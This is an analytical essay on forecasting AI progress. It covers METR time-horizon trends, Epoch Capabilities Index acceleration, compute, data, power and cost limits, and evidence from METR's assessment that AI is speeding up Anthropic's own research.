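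A rough check supports the new doubling time. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, fifteen months before the new results. Growing from there to 40 hours takes 4.1 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. Starting instead from the 3 hours 34 minutes that METR later measured for GPT-5 on the larger suite, it takes 3.5 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The 40 hours is also only a rough reading of "about a working week", so the difference between 3.6 and 4.3 months isn't good evidence that progress sped up during the year.

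Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, a weakness that will be hard to fix. The longest tasks already relied mostly on estimates in January, when METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and four attempts at a year-long task would take four working years, by which time the AI being tested would be long out of date. As time horizons get longer, they will depend more on experts' estimates of how long tasks take people.

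### Turning the trend into a date

When Bengio gave his five-year estimate in September 2025, the leading AIs had a horizon of about two hours. One possible threshold for human level is a working year, about 2,000 hours. That is a thousand times longer, or about ten doublings. Ten doublings would take 5.8 years at seven months each, a little beyond Bengio's limit, or three years at 3.6 months each.

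At the slower rate, with task length doubling every seven months, two hours grows about 380-fold in five years, to 760 hours, or nineteen working weeks. Bengio's figure therefore fits this trend if human level means handling projects of four or five months, but other definitions of human level give very different dates.

| Task length taken as human level | Doublings from 2 hours | Years at 7 months each | Years at 3.6 months each |
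|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Working week (40 hours) | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 10.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Ten working years | 13.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Forty-year career | 15.3 | 8.9 | 4.6 |

At seven months per doubling, moving the finish line from a week to a career adds more than six years.

One argument for setting the finish line at fairly short tasks is that most people spend their working year on jobs that take hours or days, and a manager or another AI can divide many large projects into pieces of that size. The argument for longer tasks is that people get better at a job by staying in it. Someone who has spent a year on a project knows why earlier attempts failed and whom to ask about the database, and a series of separate one-week tasks doesn't test whether an AI can build up that kind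 of knowledge. I don't see how the chart could settle this. At a doubling time of four months, Kokotajlo's switch from three-year tasks to one-year tasks brings his date forward by about six months.

A model's horizon also depends on the required success rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, models will reach a given task length at 80% reliability roughly two and a half doublings after they reach it at 50%, which is 17 months later at the slower rate and nine at the faster one.

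Most of the projected dates have moved closer since Bengio spoke. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 is 5.6 doublings short of a working year. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year in the middle of 2028. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, it would do so in early 2030, within Bengio's five years.

All of this assumes exponential growth. METR defends that choice by noting that an exponential fits AIs released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve whose doublings get shorter and shorter. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off. These are good reasons to summarize past growth as exponential, but weaker reasons to expect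 exponential growth in future, because an S-curve would have looked the same so far. Jonas Moss argued in a February 2026 critique, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, that METR's data can't distinguish between the possible trajectories.

### What the number leaves out

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an AI can do, measured by how long the task takes people. It doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. Running all night without achieving anything would not raise an agent's horizon.

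The human times come from people who were new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code could often finish sooner, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing equivalent work in their own job. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer eight hours to fix and the program's maintainer two. An AI that fixes it has done an eight-hour task by METR's count, but it has saved the maintainer at most two hours. METR gives this gap as one reason why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs.

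The tasks are also much tidier than most work. The instructions are complete, nobody else is involved, and a program can score the answer. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers less tidy work, the research tasks its staff give to coding agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. By comparison, an AI with a 12-hour horizon would complete about three-quarters of METR's three-hour tasks if its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's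 does.

Those four percentages are enough for a crude version of METR's fit. A straight line through each month's pair, on the same log-odds scale, puts the 50% horizon at around 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It doubles about every five months, not far from METR's trend, though from a much lower level. But the 80% horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Most of these points lie outside the range of the data, so the exact values are not very reliable. Still, the same results can look like rapid progress or near-stagnation depending on the success rate required.

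In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) calculates that, at the 80% level, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and that the gap is widening. Faisal gives his real-work figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but his ratios are less solid. He estimates the METR side of the comparison from the AIs' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the tasks that staff assign may also be impossible, an objection he addresses in an addendum. If 15% of them can't be done as written, no agent can succeed more than 85% of the time, and the 80% horizon will stay very short however good the agent is. The 50% horizon would be affected much less. Without people attempting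 the same tasks under the same rules, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the AI.

METR found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, but starting from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so an AI could have a horizon of a week in one kind of work and a few minutes in another. The measure is of little use in fields where a task's length doesn't predict whether an AI will fail. On questions about videos, METR found little correlation between how long a person takes and whether an AI succeeds, and Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship for office tasks.

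### How well the trend survives criticism

METR treats the time a human takes on each task as exact, although it may come from two or three people or from an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%.

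We would expect this from exponential growth. If every human time were too long by the same factor, correcting the times would shrink every horizon by that factor, which would lower the line on the chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. Errors that grow with task length matter more because they change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. If experts overestimated how long the longest tasks take, the true horizon would be growing more slowly than the chart shows.

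Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption. METR's formula treats each doubling in human time as an equal step in difficulty for AI, so going from three minutes to six is as big a step as going from three hours to six. They replaced log2(t) in the formula with a flexible curve f(log2 t), which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never goes down, and fitted it to the results from 228 tasks. A second version also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities within families of tasks.

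The curve was close to straight, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Both versions predicted held-out results better than the standard formula on all twelve measures tested, though for most individual AIs the difference was within the margin of error.

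Most of the correction applies to AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new formulas nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the result doesn't undermine estimates of several hours. But it makes doubling times that start from GPT-4 in 2023 harder to interpret, because part of that growth was in a range where extra minutes were easy to gain.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. The formula for the horizon doesn't use release dates, so it can't have produced the trend. They also estimated each AI's general ability at these tasks, the α in the formula, without converting it to minutes. When rescaled to fit the same chart, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show the rise in AI's ability at software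 tasks more accurately than it converts that ability to minutes.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount of heat, so equal steps on the measure may not be equal gains in ability. He thinks claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" therefore describe the measure and may not describe the AI. I think he is right about AI ability in general. The objection is weaker against a forecast that AI will be able to do month-long software projects by some date, because that forecast is about the measure itself and people can check it.

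A forecast like that still depends on how difficulty changes as tasks get longer. The longest task that Nguyen and Fithian studied takes about 30 hours, so six of the ten doublings between a two-hour task and a working year lie beyond their data. They see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relationship continues there. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement could extend the horizon from a week to a month. If they are far more difficult, the horizon could stall even while AI kept improving at the same pace.

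## Whether progress has sped up and can continue

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its doubling time fell partly because METR changed the tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks, so it offers a broader check on whether progress has sped up.

### How the index joins benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The index gets around this by estimating how hard each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. It uses this formula:

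expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how fast scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

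Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, on which it scored 68%, and a new model has taken only a hard test, on which it scored 82%. Both tests have a slope of 0.15. Solving the formula for C − D shows that the old model's capability is 5 points above the easy test's difficulty and the new model's is 10 points above the hard test's. To compare the models, we also need the difference in difficulty between the tests, which we can get from a third model that took both. If it scored 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one, its capability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 20 points harder. The new model is therefore 20 + 10 − 5 = 25 points ahead of the old one.

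Real benchmarks overlap in the same way. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-4's score on GSM8K is already so high that the test can measure little of GPT-5's lead. FrontierMath would show little about GPT-4, since even the later GPT-4o scored about zero. Models and tests between these extremes link the results at the easy end to those at the hard end.

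Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula contains no release dates or training computation, so it can't have produced an upward trend by itself. It assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which they admit is not strictly true. Anthropic's models, for instance, did better than the formula predicted on software repair and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

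The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady gains on the index therefore correspond to exponential growth in task length, so people who call AI progress linear and people who call it exponential may be describing the same trend.

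### The frontier since 2024

These are some of the models that set a record on the index when they came out, according to Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

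The record score rose by 4 points in the fifteen months after GPT-4 and by 32 in the two years after that. To test whether such a change could be chance, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compared how well a straight line and a line with one bend fit the 17 models that set records from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting bend was at 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after.

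A bent line nearly always fits better than a straight one because it has more numbers to adjust. The analysis therefore compared them using two standard scores that penalise the extra numbers. The evidence still favoured the bent line, by about 13.5 to 1 on the first score and 5.7 to 1 on the second, stricter one. Refitting the lines to resampled data gave a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3.1 times. These results are fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the change is very uncertain. The analysis also didn't test a smooth exponential curve, so the change may have been more gradual than a bend suggests.

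The 90% range for the date of the bend ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September. A likely explanation for the early date is that the two halves of the line had to meet. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines, the record rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models, and the reasoning line started nearly 5 points above the other. Extended backward, the two lines cross in early February 2024, so forcing them to meet would make a sudden jump in September look like a bend several months earlier.

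Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of its four measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress moved to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating.

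WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have recently trained for. But it has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a change.

Progress on the index seemed to pause briefly in the summer of 2026. No model released in July or August beat Claude Fable 5, while the trend line rose to 165. In November, Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* listed the best score on the index as 173. The September trend line had projected 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the record was about four months ahead of the trend but within that range.

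Some of that lead may come from refitting, since adding new results can shift every model's score. Four models from late 2025 gained about one point on average between the September data and the November page. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so it is a safer starting point. The record rose by 23 points in the fifteen months after GPT-5's release, or about 18 points a year.

### What could mislead

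The measures that show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. The index could therefore be accurate as an average of its benchmarks and still overstate progress in fields such as negotiation or nursing.

Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that this makes some models look better than they are, and reports some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights do it more. A constant amount of such training would raise every model's score about equally, so it could explain a bend in the trend only if it had increased in 2024.

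It may well have done, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became common that year and many benchmarks consist of such problems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the speed-up on both the index and METR's chart could come from the same flaw in measurement. Developers consider benchmarks when deciding what to train models to do, and people design benchmarks around what current models can do. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Results that nobody designed as a test, such as the mathematical proofs of late 2026, are more persuasive, although a computer can check those too.

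The units are another problem. A gain of 10 points is meant to be as impressive at 140 as at 100, but this depends on the formula. If each point above 133 represented half as much ability as a point below it, most of the acceleration would disappear. Benchmarks that lie wholly above 133 couldn't rule this out, because each has its own slope, so the formula could fit them just as well on the altered scale. Only benchmarks that span 133 could reveal the difference, and only if their scores follow the assumed curve.

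*Messier* (2026) partly checks Epoch's index using a separate collection of benchmark results and a simpler formula that gives all tasks the same slope. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so the index seems to put models in a sensible order. But the claimed speed-up depends on the distances between models, which rankings don't show.

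Measuring the best models is also getting harder because few tests are still difficult for them. By November, the top score was 97% on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science, and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5 was already 159 to 166 in the September data. The record takes about half a year to rise by the width of that range, so a few months of unusually fast or slow progress could easily be noise.

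### Computation and algorithms

If the speed-up is real, bigger training runs are an obvious possible cause. According to estimates in the data behind Epoch AI's analysis, training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in early 2023 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or almost fourfold a year, close to the long-run growth rate in the OECD's working paper.

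But the best model, GPT-5, used less training computation than the largest run, Grok 4. It took only about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, yet scored 3 points higher on the index when it was released a month later. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, training computation grew only about 1.6-fold a year while the record score rose by 24 points. The computation figures are rough estimates, and GPT-5's true figure could be three times higher or lower. Even so, the largest runs weren't growing unusually fast when progress sped up, so most of the speedup must have another cause.

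The effect of better algorithms is easier to see in smaller models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about a sixth of GPT-4's computation and scored 7 points higher. Doing at least as well with a sixth of the computation 21 months later means that efficiency grew at least 2.8-fold a year, which matches the OECD's figure. The uncertainty about GPT-4 alone would allow anything from 1.6-fold to 4.2-fold, and training aimed at benchmarks might have inflated the newer model's score. Ho and colleagues used the index to estimate efficiency growth more systematically, and their results were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

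Spending and power don't have to grow as fast as computation because chips keep improving. If chips deliver about 40% more computation per dollar and per watt each year, a developer that quadruples its computation every year needs about 2.9 times as much money and power each year. Both would still grow roughly 190-fold in five years.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

At the start of 2026, some people who accepted that progress had sped up expected it to slow again that year or the next. They attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which could grow very quickly at little cost because it began as a tiny part of training.

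Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning uses 1. Making reinforcement learning ten times bigger raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, which is expensive but possible. A third would raise it to 1,100, more than five times as much. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole computing budget. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain in ability, progress is fast during the first two and then slows.

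The period when developers could scale up reinforcement learning at little extra expense may have ended early. According to the notes to Epoch AI's data, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computation as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. For Grok 4, released three months later, the estimate is between 10% and 100%, with the upper figure based on a slide from xAI's launch event. If the slide is right, that period had ended for at least one developer by the summer of 2025.

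A slowdown should then have been visible in 2026. On one version of the argument, METR's doubling time would return to seven months by the end of the year. Instead, the length of tasks that AI can manage was still doubling in about four months or less, and the record on the index was at or above its trend line. The slowdown could still come in 2027, but that would be later than forecast.

The arithmetic about computing budgets is right, so one of the other assumptions probably failed. Developers may have learned to get more from each unit of reinforcement learning, for example by choosing better practice problems. They may also have found gains elsewhere, or AI may have begun to speed up the research. On a more optimistic reading of the argument, if researchers could find one method that greatly improved AI for little extra computation, they could find another, and progress would depend less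 on the supply of chips and power than people had assumed.

### Limits on data, power, chips and money

The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a study for Google DeepMind in which Epoch AI extended the trends in computation, power and data to 2030. The study found that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. Like the similar estimate in the OECD's working paper, it leaves open what happens after 2030.

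If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, occupies about 145,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, the run needs about 200 megawatts. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $700 million. These figures are approximate. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, by mid-2030 it would be about a thousand times the size of Grok 4's.

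Text for pretraining could run short first. Alibaba's Qwen2 used 7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in June 2024, and Qwen2.5 used 18 trillion three months later. Developers usually enlarge the model and its data together, so four times the computation calls for about twice the data. If there are 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, a dataset that doubled each year from 18 trillion in September 2024 would use it all by late 2028. Twice as much text would delay that by only a year.

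Developers can get more out of the same text by training on it several times. They can also buy private data, use images and video, or have AI write new examples. Reinforcement learning needs much less human writing, because the model produces its own attempts and a checker scores them. A shortage of text would therefore slow progress most in subjects where attempts are hard to check.

**Power.** Training a model with a thousand times Grok 4's computation would raise the power needed from 200 megawatts to 200 gigawatts. If chips became 40% more efficient each year for five years, that would fall to about 38 gigawatts. Training for 300 days instead of 100 would reduce it further to about 13 gigawatts, the output of thirteen large nuclear reactors. One site is unlikely to have that much power by 2030, since power stations and grid connections take years to build. Developers could build their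 own gas plants, divide a run between several sites, or accept slower growth. By the time a longer run finishes, however, researchers may have found better ways to train the model.

How soon a chip shortage would limit training runs depends on how fast factories expand. If the world's supply of AI computation grows 2.5-fold a year and the computation used in the largest training run grows fourfold, that run's share of the supply grows 1.6-fold a year. A share of 2% in mid-2025 would reach a third in mid-2031 and the whole supply in late 2033. The practical limit would come earlier, because other companies want chips and a developer also needs them for experiments and for its customers. New factories take several years to build, so a shortage in 2031 would partly reflect decisions that companies make in 2027 and 2028.

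If spending keeps growing at its present rate, the cost of a training run will rise about 190-fold in five years, from $700 million to roughly $130 billion in mid-2030. A very large company or a group of investors might pay that if AI were earning enough. After three more years, the cost would reach about $3 trillion, around a tenth of what the United States produces in a year. Spending is therefore very unlikely to keep growing this fast far into the 2030s unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Developers can delay the limit by increasing their sales or improving their algorithms. Some forecasters conclude that human-level AI will either come during the present expansion or take much longer, because progress would slow once spending could no longer multiply each year.

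New models can cost more to use than the ones they replace. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reports that the model had the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at 53.3%, but also the highest cost, about $2,174 for the whole test. If gains come from letting models think for longer, those gains will appear on benchmarks before most users can afford them.

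This limit comes at different times for different tasks, depending on what each is worth. A few dollars is cheap for an hour of a programmer's work but expensive for answering a customer's question. If a task cost $3 and the price rose by 60% with every new model, it would take about six models to reach $50. Meanwhile, small, cheap models catch up with the best older ones. GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, scored 146 on the index, while o1, the best model eight months earlier, had scored 143. The price of the best available AI can therefore rise while the price of a given level of ability falls, and users who can wait several months avoid much of the increase.

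## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI progress may have kept up its pace in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the research behind it. Evidence on whether this happened has to come from inside AI companies, because public benchmark scores measure how good a model is, not what made it better. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how fast the company's research and development (R&D) is moving and how much AI contributes.

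### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

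Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. One helpful record was the date each model became available to most employees. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so outsiders who follow releases may be late to notice a change in pace.

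Most of the METR team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear goals, and a program or a language model can grade them. The team would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public evidence for a speedup is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8). According to a METR report quoted in Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), progress on benchmarks over the past year equaled that of the two years before that.

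That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, so AECI alone isn't enough to establish that the pace doubled.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, so some of its acceleration may be a return to its earlier pace.

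The public index shows an even smaller change. Its record score rose by about 18 points a year after GPT-5 came out, only 1.2 times as fast as the 15.5 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025. This is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but it doesn't refute METR's finding, because the public index leaves out unreleased models and mixes companies that may be moving at different speeds.

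### A jump or a steeper line

Mowshowitz accepts that someone could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards (the document a developer publishes with a model), to METR's 1.9.

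The difference between a lasting increase in pace and a one-off gain matters for any forecast. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year. If the pace doubles, they rise by 30 points in each of the next two years. If a new model instead adds a one-off 15 points to the usual rise, they rise by 30 points in the first year but only 15 in the second. With a year of data and wide error bars, these cases can be hard to tell apart.

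Both explanations could also be partly true. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace has reached about double the earlier rate but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, Anthropic has still sped up considerably, but less of last year's gain would be repeated.

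### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but its rough guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8.

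The interviews suggest one way this could happen. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more now that AI writes the code. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. A third researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic removed from the published text, leaving only a note that it was a factor other than AI. Anthropic's staff could see the evidence, and they disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

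Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a cut mattered. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

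The hidden evidence may be no stronger than the public evidence. METR found much of it open to several interpretations, and its overall estimate, after seeing everything, was close to the index's. The hidden evidence matters more for judging the cause, because METR's reasons for crediting AI were mostly cut. This makes the 80% harder to check than the doubling. METR's view that no bottleneck is likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year is also harder to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers that view a significant finding.

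There is some reason to trust METR over Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The evidence can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public version would have left readers with too low a figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

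Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

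In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had done so. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, thinks both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company expects its research to go.

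Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The difference may be partly due to definitions. METR compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping a little, whereas the policy's baseline is an earlier time, before AI was helping. And if AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was, with hiring and other changes accounting for the rest of the increase, someone could reasonably say either that AI has doubled progress or that it hasn't quite.

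The filing shows that the company, which knows its own research best, expects AI to speed up that research a great deal, but it doesn't provide a second measurement of how much AI has already done so.

### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works out how much in three steps.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which combines training computation with better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between two models as how many times more computation the older model's algorithms would have needed to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt them. Suppose computation normally accounts for 40% of this growth and algorithms for 60%. If the pace doubles, a period that used to bring 100 units of progress brings 200. Computation is growing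 as before and still contributes 40, so algorithms have to contribute 160 instead of 60, or about 2.7 times as much. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to algorithms having contributed between two-thirds and half of past growth.

The second step estimates how much labour must speed up to produce the improvement in algorithms. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so the pace of research rises only with the square root of labour, and labour must speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms. To allow for uncertainty, she widens the range for algorithms to 2 to 3 times, which requires labour to speed up by 4 to 9 times.

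Written out, the first two steps are:

a = 1 + (S − 1) / s

L = a^(1/b)

Here S is the factor by which AI speeds up overall progress, s is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and a is how many times faster algorithms must improve. The weight of labour in research is b, and the labour uplift L is the factor by which AI must speed up the researchers. The table starts from S = 2, s = 60% and b = 0.5, then changes one assumption at a time.

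| Assumption | Algorithms must improve | Researchers must speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.7 times as fast | 7.1 times |
| AI speeds up overall progress 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| AI speeds it up 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |
| AI speeds it up 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| Algorithms supplied 43% of past progress | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Labour matters twice as much as experiments | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |
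| Experiments matter twice as much as labour | 2.7 times | 19 times |
| Computation for experiments is double its usual trend | 2.7 times | 3.6 times |

The 43% comes from the OECD working paper's figures, in which computation quadruples and algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient each year. The last row matters because METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a company can expand its experiments without enlarging its training runs.

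Cotra's third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the lab speeds up. She thinks several months of this might raise the necessary uplift to about 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

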